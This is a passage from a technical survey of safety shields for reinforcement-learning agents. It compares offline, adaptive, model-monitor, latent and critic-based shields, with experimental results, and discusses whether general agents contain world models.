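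$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}},$$

which for 100 samples and $\tau=0.05$ is 13.6 percentage points, compared with an upper end of 3.6% for an outcome that the other method never observed. The authors say that tighter intervals may be possible.

The dataset comes from an existing policy, and the aim is to find a better one without any new trials. Existing methods change the policy only where there is enough data and keep its old behaviour elsewhere, which is safe only if the old behaviour was safe. Galesloot and colleagues therefore apply the shield to the old policy as well, so the new policy can use only permitted actions. With high confidence, each permitted action leaves some way to reach a target state while keeping the probability of failure below the threshold. However, the shield ignores past risks, so the risk of a whole run can exceed the threshold, as it did in the four-step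 task.

The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In Pac-Man with two ghosts, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies trained on small datasets never reached the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones sometimes fell in.

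No learner caused harm in these experiments, but the policy that collected the data may have. It chose half of its actions at random in three benchmarks and 95% in the fourth, where a boat paddles above a waterfall. Records of a careful human operator would contain few actions that seem dangerous, so the shield would have to treat those actions as possibly very risky. It could block them, but the records would contain too few examples to identify the harmless ones.

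### Learning the shield's model during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect the data itself. Their method assumes a known graph but no simulator that can start from any state, so every sample may carry a real risk. A Q-learning agent acts in the environment while the program counts the agent's transitions. By default, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

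At the start there are no counts, so almost every action looks too risky and the shield mostly uses its fallback, which permits the actions closest to the safest one available. Blocked actions produce no data, so the shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones and may block a harmless action forever.

The researchers solve this by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, it picks a random action from the full list, including the blocked ones. When they limited random actions to permitted ones, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes. Because exploration ignores the shield, training has no safety guarantee. In a 20-step episode, the agent has a 64% chance of taking at least one step without the shield.

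The researchers also tried an optimistic shield. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. A third option used point estimates. Their default was a robust shield with intervals that start from a prior guess and narrow quickly as data arrives. These intervals approach the true probabilities in the long run but, unlike Hoeffding's, come with no guarantee after a finite number of samples. The intervals with a guarantee needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

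The experiments covered five environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. In most environments, the default shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. Shielding made the largest difference in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final unshielded policy had a 99.2% chance of an unsafe episode. The chance was about 4% with the default shield and 4.5% with the shield that knew the true probabilities, but the adaptive shield's policy earned less than half as much reward.

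The length of the shield's lookahead can matter more than the accuracy of its probabilities. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then has to stay on the road it chose for 100 steps.

| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
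| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At every tested lookahead up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps, the length of the road, it always took the safe one. Blocking actions later would not have helped, because the only real choice comes at the start. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead improves safety and lowers reward somewhat, with no sudden jump.

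Brorholt and colleagues describe their algorithm as model-based, because it learns an approximate MDP for the shield, but with a model-free part, because the agent uses Q-learning. They add that most other learning algorithms could replace Q-learning. The system calculates risks without the Q-table and ranks rewards without the MDP, so specifying which component uses the model is more informative than labelling the whole system.

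The learner and the shield do affect each other through the data, though. The shield's model is accurate only where the learner has been, and the learner goes where it expects rewards. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, this made the robust shield less safe than one might expect. The agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, so the intervals along that route became narrow and the route looked safer than unfamiliar alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed. A different learner would produce a different dataset and so a different shield, whereas replacing the learner in the water tank example left the shield's model unchanged.

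### Unknown states and unknown physics

The methods above start from a known graph. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) try to do without one in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their program records every sequence of the agent's actions and observations in a tree, where each history starts as a separate state. It then merges histories that appear to lead to the same situation. For example, if two histories both end with a water tank at 98 litres and the valve open, an overflow after one indicates that the other could also lead to an overflow.

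Merging too many histories can make harmless actions look dangerous, so the program merges two histories only if it has recorded a long enough sequence of the same events after both. It also treats actions it has no record of as safe, whereas a robust shield treats uncertainty as danger. The learner can therefore explore freely, but the shield can block only harms that resemble ones it has recorded.

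A theorem guarantees safety once the learned model covers everything the system can do, but it does not limit the number of accidents before then. The model eventually covers what matters if the agent keeps trying all permitted actions and its episodes are long enough. The method also requires a system that always reacts the same way to the same actions by the agent and the environment, so the researchers removed hidden randomness from their benchmarks.

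The shield was tested in 30 trainings on each of seven benchmarks, and on every one it reduced the number of episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game the reduction was about 77%. In a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controllers were slightly less safe than those trained without a shield. The shield can make training safer without prior knowledge of the system, but it cannot prevent the first accident of each kind.

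*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the physics of machines with continuous motion. This statistical method predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which is larger where there is little data. The system also has a simple backup controller and a known region of states that this controller never leaves, called an invariant set.

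Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner took that action and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. Checking for a way back before every action lets the learner leave the invariant set and explore a larger area.

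Goodall and Belardinelli prove a lower bound on the probability of safety that holds for any learner. The proof assumes that the machine's motion is smooth enough, that the predicted uncertainties are large enough to cover the real errors, and that the predictions are close to bell-shaped distributions. It also takes the backup controller and its invariant set as given. This is a strong assumption for a machine with unknown physics, because finding a region that the machine never leaves under a given controller requires knowing a good deal about the machine.

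In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training. It had some early in training because the uncertainty estimates were not yet accurate. In a task with a hopping robot, the shield replaced the learner's action with the backup controller's at every step, and this kept the robot upright and earned the full bonus for doing so. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that for complex machines, performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the invariant set.

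### Checking the model against events

A shield's designers can also start from a model that may be wrong and check it while the system runs. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that any model people could build "necessarily deviates from the real world". Their method, also called ModelPlex, turns a safety proof about a model into tests that a running machine can perform. It is part of KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that Fulton and Platzer used for their car-following experiment.

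ModelPlex produces two kinds of test. A controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is one that the proof covers, which is the job of a post-shield. A model monitor compares the state before and after the action and checks whether the model could have produced that change. For the water tank with an open valve, a model monitor would check that

$$L\le L^{+}\le L+2,$$

where $L$ is the old level and $L^{+}$ the level one second later. For a car, the test would come from differential equations, but ModelPlex reduces it in advance to arithmetic on the measured values, so the computer in the car only has to insert numbers.

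*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how the test extends the safety proof to the real machine, one step at a time. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. If the monitor confirms that the model could have moved from the old state to the new one, the proof also covers the new state. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this with Simplex, an older design that also uses monitors to guard an untrusted controller. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitors are correct, and it checks the physical model as well as the control decisions.

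A passed test confirms that the model matched what just happened, but it cannot ensure that the model will match the next second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to imprecise sensors, points out that errors in the physical model can be seen only through their effects. The monitors detect these errors as early as possible, and according to the model, a fallback that acts at once could then recover, but the failed test has just shown that the model is wrong. In the tank with the wider pipe, the first failed test could come when an overflow was already unavoidable.

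Another approach is to prove safety with the uncertain numbers left as unknowns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train with acceleration $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the control signal and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The designers prove the controller safe once, for any values within some bounds, and statistical inference tightens the bounds while the train runs. The method requires that tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive, so new data never invalidates an earlier decision. For the tank, one could prove that opening the valve at level $L$ is safe if $L+3b<100$, where $b$ is an upper bound on the inflow. Lowering $b$ from 3 to 2 would raise the cut-off from 90 to 93 litres without a new proof. The shield remains safe only while the true values lie within the bounds.

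### Several candidate models at once

If designers doubt the form of the model as well as its numbers, they can prepare several models. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, equip each candidate with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Let $M_i$ be the set of candidates that remain at step $i$. The learner may take an action only if every remaining candidate's controller monitor permits it:

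$$A_i=\{a\in A:\ \text{every } m\in M_i \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s_i\}.$$

After the action, the algorithm discards each candidate whose model monitor rules out the observed result, and continues with the rest as $M_{i+1}$.

For example, suppose the tank's outlet is closed and the inlet pipe is one of three sizes, which deliver exactly 1, 2 or 3 litres per second. At first the learner must allow for the largest size, so it may open the valve only at 90 litres or below. If the level then rises by 2 litres in the first second, this rules out the other two sizes, and the limit rises to 93 litres.

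The method is safe if one of the original candidate models is accurate and the learner always has at least one action that all the remaining candidates permit. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the algorithm never discards it. Every action the learner takes is therefore permitted under that model, and the model's safety proof guarantees that the next state is safe. The algorithm does not need to identify the accurate candidate, and the learner can use any method to choose among the permitted actions.

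The learner can discard wrong candidates sooner by preferring actions that all candidates permit but for which they predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that only the accurate model eventually remains if, in every state, some safe action can refute each wrong candidate. This condition often doesn't hold. If the tank's candidates were ranges, such as an inflow of up to 2 and an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, a rise of 2 litres would contradict neither, and the limit would stay at 90 litres. Including a very cautious candidate makes it more likely that the set contains an accurate model, but if no observation can refute that candidate, the learner must obey its restrictions permanently.

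The paper also offers ways to generate candidate models together with their proofs. Its tools can add a disturbance to the equations, turn a stationary obstacle into a moving one, or learn simple linear equations from earlier data. In the main experiment, a car had to keep its distance from the car in front while an unknown factor, which changed between episodes, scaled its acceleration. In 1,000 training episodes, the new method caused no crashes and earned more reward than the authors' 2018 method, which caused 204 crashes. In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step onto the road. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates for the second task, since a model that was wrong at the intersection might be right for the pedestrian.

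These experiments test how to act safely "given a set of possible models that contains the one true model". Neither they nor the theorem covers the case where the set lacks an accurate model. For example, if the pipe delivers 4 litres per second, all three candidates permit the learner to open the valve at 90 litres. A second later the level is 94, which refutes all three, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the level reaches 102 and the tank overflows.

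The published algorithm also stops restricting the learner once no candidates remain, because it permits every action that no remaining candidate rules out. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same flaw, and switching to a backup controller would fix it here too. But proving that the backup is safe would require a model that is still correct at that point.

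## When the learner has a model too, or the shield has none

In most of the systems so far, the model that the safety guarantee depends on was easy to tell apart from the learner. This is harder when the learner has its own neural world model, when the shield uses that model, or when the shield blocks actions without predicting any next state. The simplest case is a planning agent behind a shield with a separate model. As with the water tank, the agent's model can raise the agent's reward and reduce the number of blocked actions, but the safety proof does not depend on that model.

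### Looking ahead in the game itself

The most accurate model a shield can have is the program that runs the environment. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built such a shield for games of the Atari 2600, an old console that researchers use as a test bed. The state of a game fits into 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, and the game is deterministic apart from how it starts. A shield can therefore save the state in the emulator, try an action, check the result and restore the saved state.

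The researchers wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as not losing a life or, in *Assault*, not letting the gun overheat. To detect violations, their program reads the life counter, the score or the colours of certain pixels. They tested six agents trained with well-known algorithms. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for all agents. Many of the violations were easy to avoid. In *Assault*, for example, an agent only has to stop firing when the heat bar is nearly full.

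The shield first simulates the agent's choices for a few frames. If they lead to a violation, it goes back and searches for another path, then executes the agent's highest-ranked action that starts a safe path. With 18 possible actions, looking five frames ahead can mean checking $18^5$ paths, or about 1.9 million, although the search usually finds a safe one quickly. If no safe path exists, the shield executes the agent's original choice.

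With five frames of lookahead, the shield ensured every property whose violations result from very recent actions, but it did little for the others. In *Bowling*, for example, a ball that misses all the pins left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier. In the full version of the paper, which counts 43 properties, Giacobbe and colleagues report that one agent violated 26 of them in every run, with or without the shield.

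The emulator's predictions are exact, so any remaining weakness comes from the short lookahead or a mistake in the violation detector. The shield can guarantee that the agent never starts a path to a violation within five frames if it could have avoided one, but the agent may have no safe option left in the sixth frame. A one-step lookahead had the same weakness in the windy street. A longer lookahead would help, but in *Bowling* the number of paths would be enormous.

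### A planning agent behind the simulator

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) applied this kind of shield to Dreamer, a model-based agent that learns a neural world model from its observations and trains its policy on trajectories simulated with that model. They compared this shielded agent with an unshielded Dreamer and with one whose shield used Dreamer's own model.

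In one task, the agent had to avoid red squares on a grid, either in a fixed layout or in a new one each time. In the other, a car had to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, and its controls sometimes got stuck and repeated the previous action. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | No shield | Shield uses the simulator | Shield uses the agent's model |
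|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | violations in training | 2,306 | 0 | 1,262 |
| | violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | test reward | 13,148 | 12,468 | 15,067 |
| Changing grid | violations in training | 15,309 | 0 | 14,018 |
| | violations per test episode | 33.7 | 0 | 4.5 |
| | test reward | 6,825 | 1,938 | 8,084 |
| Cliff, stuck 10% of the time | violations in training | 90 | 24 | 58 |
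| | violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | test reward | 10.76 | 10.50 | 8.57 |
| Cliff, stuck 50% of the time | violations in training | 158 | 80 | 92 |
| | violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| | test reward | 6.63 | 7.10 | 8.10 |

In the grids, where nothing is random, the simulator's shield prevented every violation from the first step of training, when Dreamer's model was still useless. In the cliff task, the shield could not try every possible sequence of stuck controls, so it sampled 1,024 futures at each step and sometimes missed a dangerous one. Both results fit the claim that an agent's safety depends on the shield's predictions when the shield is external.

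The external shield does affect the agent's model, however. He and colleagues compared what the three agents predicted for the same ten moves in the grid, and the agent behind the simulator's shield predicted them less accurately than the agent that shared its model with its shield. They write that this may be because it never entered a red square and so had trouble representing one. This might also help explain its low reward in the changing grid, because a planner that cannot represent the red squares will keep proposing routes through them, and would follow those routes if the shield were removed.

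### One learned model for agent and shield

The right-hand column of the table describes what He and colleagues call latent shielding. Dreamer's model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The researchers added an output that predicts whether a latent state breaks the safety rule. To train this output, they need the environment to report each violation after it happens, but nobody has to write an abstraction.

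Before each action, the shield simulates up to 20 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's own policy, for two steps in the grids and six in the cliff task. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield checks other actions. If none of them looks safe, it picks one at random.

Continuing with the agent's own policy saves computation, because the shield does not examine moves that the agent is unlikely to make. It also makes the shield's decision depend on both the learner's model and its policy. The probabilistic shields described earlier rate an action by how safe it is if the agent does its best to stay safe afterwards, so the rating is the same for every learner.

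This kind of shield cannot protect the agent at the start. An untrained violation predictor might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the predictor. In the grids, He and colleagues therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes, then used it in every third episode up to the 20th, every second episode up to the 30th, and every episode after that. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained on this schedule earned more reward than agents that had the shield from the start.

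He and colleagues say that their method gives up the formal guarantee, that safety depends on how accurately the model captures the real environment, and that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are. In the changing grid, latent shielding reduced violations by only 8% in training but by 87% in testing. In the cliff task with frequently stuck controls, the shared model seems to do better than the simulator, with 0.18 violations per test episode against 0.22, but results varied by much more than this difference from episode to episode.

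### Why one error can mislead both

As in the water-tank example, when an agent and a shield share a model, any error in the model affects both. If the model marks a crane's location as open air, the agent plans a route through the crane and the shield approves it.

Planning makes this worse, because a planner looks for the actions that its model rates best, and some of those owe their rating to an error. Suppose a drone can choose among ten equally fast routes, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and its model estimates each risk from 20 recorded flights. The chance that a given route shows no crash in 20 flights is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The chance that at least one of the ten shows none is

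$$1-(1-0.36)^{10}\approx 0.99.$$

The planner will almost certainly find a route whose estimated risk is zero under its model, and a shield that uses the same model and a 1% threshold will let the drone fly it. If the shield had estimated each route's risk from 20 other flights, it would have had a 64% chance of blocking the chosen route.

That second set of flights helps only because its errors are independent of the first set's. Two networks trained on the same recordings may well miss the same crane, even if different teams built them.

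Goodall and Belardinelli developed latent shielding further in several papers. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), they use a single learned model to train the policy that plays the game, train a backup policy that minimises expected harm, and look ahead for the shield. When the shield predicts a violation, the backup policy takes over, which is better than a random action. The method also uses safety critics, networks that estimate future harm directly, to account for harm beyond the end of the imagined futures. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the main paper on the method, and *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends it beyond games with a fixed list of moves.

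The Atari paper also gives statistical bounds on how accurately the shield predicts a violation. The error in such a prediction has two sources. One is that the shield imagines only $m$ futures, and the other is that the model itself is wrong. If the model's probability for any event in the next step is off by at most $\alpha$, then with confidence $1-\tau$ the estimated risk over $H$ steps differs from the true risk by at most

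$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2m}}+H\alpha.$$

With 185 imagined futures and 95% confidence, the first term is 10 percentage points, and more computation can make it as small as the designers like. The second term does not shrink however many futures the shield imagines. With $\alpha$ at 1% and 20 steps of lookahead it adds another 20 points. For a neural network, moreover, nobody can usually name an $\alpha$ that holds in places the agent has not yet visited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accordingly observe that shields with learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite number of samples. (Their own method provides one for finite models, as described above.)

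### When the agent's own model carries the guarantee

Sharing a model is much less dangerous if the model comes with reliable margins of error. In the example with ten routes, a cautious estimate would put the crash risk of a route with no crashes in 20 flights as high as 17%, so the shield would block that route. Control engineers have used such margins to build agents that use their own learned models to stay safe.

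The usual way to act on a model is model-predictive control. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, observes the result and plans again. Koller and colleagues made this safe for a learning system in 2018. They modeled the machine's motion with a Gaussian process and let the controller follow a plan only if every state within the predicted margins of error was safe and the plan ended in a region where a known backup controller could keep the machine safe.

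The proof is again by induction. If the current plan meets both conditions, then after its first action, the rest of the plan followed by the backup controller still meets them. The controller therefore always has an acceptable plan, even if its search for a better one fails. As long as the real motion stays within the margins, the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had taken a related approach in 2017. They used a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like height in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the machine moves towards the bottom and never climbs over the rim. The agent may explore only the part of the bowl where the method has checked that the number would fall under every motion the margins allow. As more data narrows the margins, this part grows. The researchers trained a neural network this way to balance a simulated pendulum,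 which never fell over during training.

In both methods the guarantee depends on the agent's model. Replacing the model with random numbers would invalidate the proof and very probably make the machine fail. But the guarantee does not depend on the agent's goal, since the planner can pursue any reward among the acceptable plans. The division between learner and shield is now within the agent, between the part that ranks plans and the part that rejects them.

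Whether to call the rejecting part a shield then depends mostly on where it is placed in the system. The recovery-based shield that Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2026 uses the same components as the 2018 controller, but places them around a separate learner instead of inside a planner.

The guarantee also depends on information that the agent did not learn. Someone has to supply the backup controller or the Lyapunov function and choose the Gaussian process's prior, an assumption made before any data about how smoothly the machine's motion varies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that guarantees of this type rest on the prior and on a known Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct in practice. If the prior is wrong, the margins are wrong too. For example, a model based on a prior that assumes smooth motion will predict with high confidence that a car will keep its grip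 on the next metre of road, even if that metre is icy.

Without margins like these, a learned model doesn't provide that support. Many model-based agents use their model only to generate extra training data for a model-free learner. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that this reduces the number of real trials but gives no formal guarantee.

### Estimating harm without predicting the next state

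A shield can also do without a model of transitions. A safety critic learns to estimate harm in the same way as Q-learning estimates reward. Let $c$ be 1 if a step causes harm and 0 if it does not. After each step, the critic corrects its estimate for the action just taken:

$$C(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,C(s,a)+\eta\big[c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,C(s',a')\big].$$

Here $a'$ is the agent's next action under its policy. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $C(s,a)$ approaches the probability that the agent will cause harm at some point after taking $a$ in $s$. A shield can then block every action whose estimate is above a threshold. As in Q-learning, the update does not use the transition probabilities.

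Bethell and colleagues built a shield around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. Their autoencoder learns to separate safe from unsafe combinations of state and action in this compressed form, so the shield can classify a new action by comparing it with the most similar recorded ones. According to Brorholt and colleagues, the method first learns the shield and then adjusts the safety threshold while the agent trains.

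These shields start without knowledge, so they need experience of harm. He and colleagues see another disadvantage in that a critic produces only a number, whereas an engineer can replay the imagined accident that led a latent shield to override an action.

Even so, a shield with a good critic could be as safe as one with a model. For the windy street, the designers used the probability of a gust to compute a table of risks, and a critic learns the same kind of number. Once they had the table, they could delete the model and the shield would still block the same moves. A shield therefore doesn't need transition probabilities while it is running.

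The proof needs them, because somebody has to show that the numbers are right. Let $\beta(s)$ be a table's figure for the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The table never understates this risk if $\beta$ is 1 in every unsafe state and, in every other state,

$$\beta(s)\;\ge\;\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a table inductive and build their shield on a version of this condition that covers a set of possible probabilities. The table can come from any source, including a critic trained by trial and error, provided that it passes the test in every state. But the test contains $P$, so using a learned critic in a proof requires a transition model.

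Under the broad definition used here, the critic is itself a very narrow world model, because it predicts whether harm will follow an action. The term covers many kinds of model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations together with actions.

A critic is too narrow for many of the things people want a world model for. Suppose one action crashes the drone immediately 5% of the time, while another always takes it safely to a corner from which 5% of flights end in a crash. With $\gamma$ at 1, a critic gives both actions a value of 0.05, so its values don't show where either action leads. If the city then bans flights over a school, only the new rule has to be added to a transition model for the shield to recompute the risks, whereas a critic has to learn them again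 from violations. The critic's values also describe only one policy and go out of date when that policy changes.

So a shield without a transition model still depends on a prediction about the environment. But that prediction covers only one question, and checking it requires a broader model or a great many trials.

### World models inside model-free agents

A model-free agent may make such predictions even if no one designed it to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for them in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a neural network trained on 250 million moves by a model-free method. It runs its computation three times before each move,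 but it has no component for predicting the next state.

The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained only on the board, and their predictions together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes improved during the wait.

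A network might represent such a route without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's activity. They designed levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, then added the patterns that the probes had learned to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as planned. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns. Edits to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

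This is good evidence that the agent plans, at least in Sokoban. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second network design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. The probes show only what this agent expects to do and where the boxes will go as a result. A shield also needs predictions for moves the agent does not intend to make, which a transition model would provide.

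Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a much more general claim. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and that succeeds at each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. From this agent's choices alone, one can estimate every transition probability in its environment with an error of at most

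$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability. So an agent that is competent enough over long sequences of sub-goals contains a world model, whatever its designers intended.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a drone is flying over an open field, where a gust only pushes it off course. It must fly east $n$ times, and its first move commits it to a bet that there will be either at most $k$ gusts or more than $k$. It achieves its goal only if it wins the bet, so a competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. An observer can repeat the bet with different values of $k$ and estimate how often gusts occur from the value at which the agent switches.

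In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) found simpler bets that give a more accurate answer. The agent bets either on a gust on the next flight or on no gust for $r$ flights in a row. If gusts occur on 5% of flights, the probability of 58 calm flights in a row is 5.10%, and the probability of 59 is 4.85%. A perfect agent therefore bets on calm when $r$ is 58 and on a gust when $r$ is 59. From this switch alone, the observer can infer that the probability of a gust is between 4.96% and 5.03%.

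### The theorem's premises

The theorem does not apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities. The original proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the error is larger. Cifuentes also points out that the new theorem applies even to an agent that observes nothing, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without detecting it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent would not need information about the underlying world.

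In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the premise of uniform competence. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, every imperfect agent of a certain kind does worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition.

This objection is weaker than it first appears. Lu and colleagues' proof covers agents that choose actions based only on the current state, so they cannot count the gusts so far. Richens and colleagues fix the length of the goals in advance, and their proof requires the agent to be competent at only $n$ of them. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, although their agents failed completely at some goals. Still, Lu and colleagues are surely right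 that a real agent will know some parts of its world much better than others.

The theorem also requires that the agent can get from every state to every other state, and this premise matters more for safety. A drone that has crashed for good cannot return to the air, so the theorem does not cover an environment with permanent harm unless the arrival of a new drone counts as part of that environment. The Sokoban agent also cannot undo some moves, because a box in a corner stays there until the next level.

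### Why a hidden model does not give a proof

An agent with an accurate hidden model may well behave more safely than one without. Even in new situations, it can foresee that a push will trap a box or that a route leads to a dead end. But in several ways, the hidden model falls short of what a shield's proof requires.

Rare events, such as a jammed valve or a third gust in a row, are one problem. For a perfect agent and goals made up of 101 sub-goals, the formula of Richens and colleagues allows an error of 3.1 percentage points for an event with a probability of 5%. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, it allows an error of 0.45 points, more than four times the probability itself. The agent could act as if the event never happened and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the true value for this event, the agent would have to master goals with about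 200,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent need not learn such unlikely transitions.

It is also hard to establish that a given agent meets the premise. Its failure rate is defined relative to the best possible agent, whose performance depends on the transition probabilities one is trying to find. This does not matter for easy goals, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time must be close to the best. But the informative bets are close ones, where even a perfect agent wins only about half the time. The certification algorithm of Lu and colleagues has the same difficulty, because it takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it.

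Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract the hidden model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe in environments that nobody knows how to model by hand. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would need it most. This would save a lot of modelling work. But a shield computed from the extracted model would still depend on that model, so its designers would have to show that the model covers the real environment, including rare events that the agent had no need to learn.

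A model inside an agent does not restrict what the agent does. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A learner trained to flood the water tank would benefit from an accurate model of the inflow as much as a learner trained to prevent flooding.

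## How a learner adapts to having its actions blocked

A shielded learner learns only from what happens after the shield has filtered its actions, so the shield also influences the policy it learns. The learner may come to avoid blocked actions, keep proposing them, or steer towards situations where the shield blocks less. The outcome depends on how the learner updates its values and whether it records the action it chose or the action that reached the environment.

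### Why learning still converges behind a fixed shield

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield that never changes does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. Their argument treats the shield as part of the environment. A state of the combined system is a pair $(s,g)$ of the environment's state and the shield's own state. When the learner proposes action $a$, the shield executes some action $b$ with probability $\sigma(b\mid s,g,a)$, and if $a$ is safe, then $b$ is simply $a$. The combined transition probabilities are

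$$P'\big((s',g')\mid(s,g),a\big)=\sum_{b\,:\,\delta(g,f(s),b)=g'}\sigma(b\mid s,g,a)\,P(s'\mid s,b).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side changes over time, so this "product MDP" is an ordinary MDP. An algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore converges on this one.

The learner has to see $g$, although the safety proof did not require it to. For the water tank, $g$ includes how many seconds the valve must keep its setting. A learner that sees only the level might propose "close" twice at 50 litres and get two different results, because the valve opened a minute ago in one case and a second ago in the other. To this learner, the tank does not behave like an MDP. The learner can do without $g$ only if the current label determines it, as it may for a simple rule such as "never enter a wall".

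The shield must also choose its replacements in a fixed way. It may pick them at random, but the probabilities must stay the same throughout training. Suppose a shield replaces an action with a substitute worth 2 points the first 1,000 times the learner proposes it. An update then makes the shield permit the action, which is worth 10. A learner that averages all its experience will value the action at 6 after 1,000 more tries, and at 9 after 7,000 more. If the shield keeps changing, the learner has no fixed value to approach.

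The convergence argument does not cover the adaptive shields described earlier until they stop changing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists convergence among the properties of shields, and also the option of tightening or relaxing the risk threshold as the agent improves, but a designer cannot count on convergence while the threshold is still changing.

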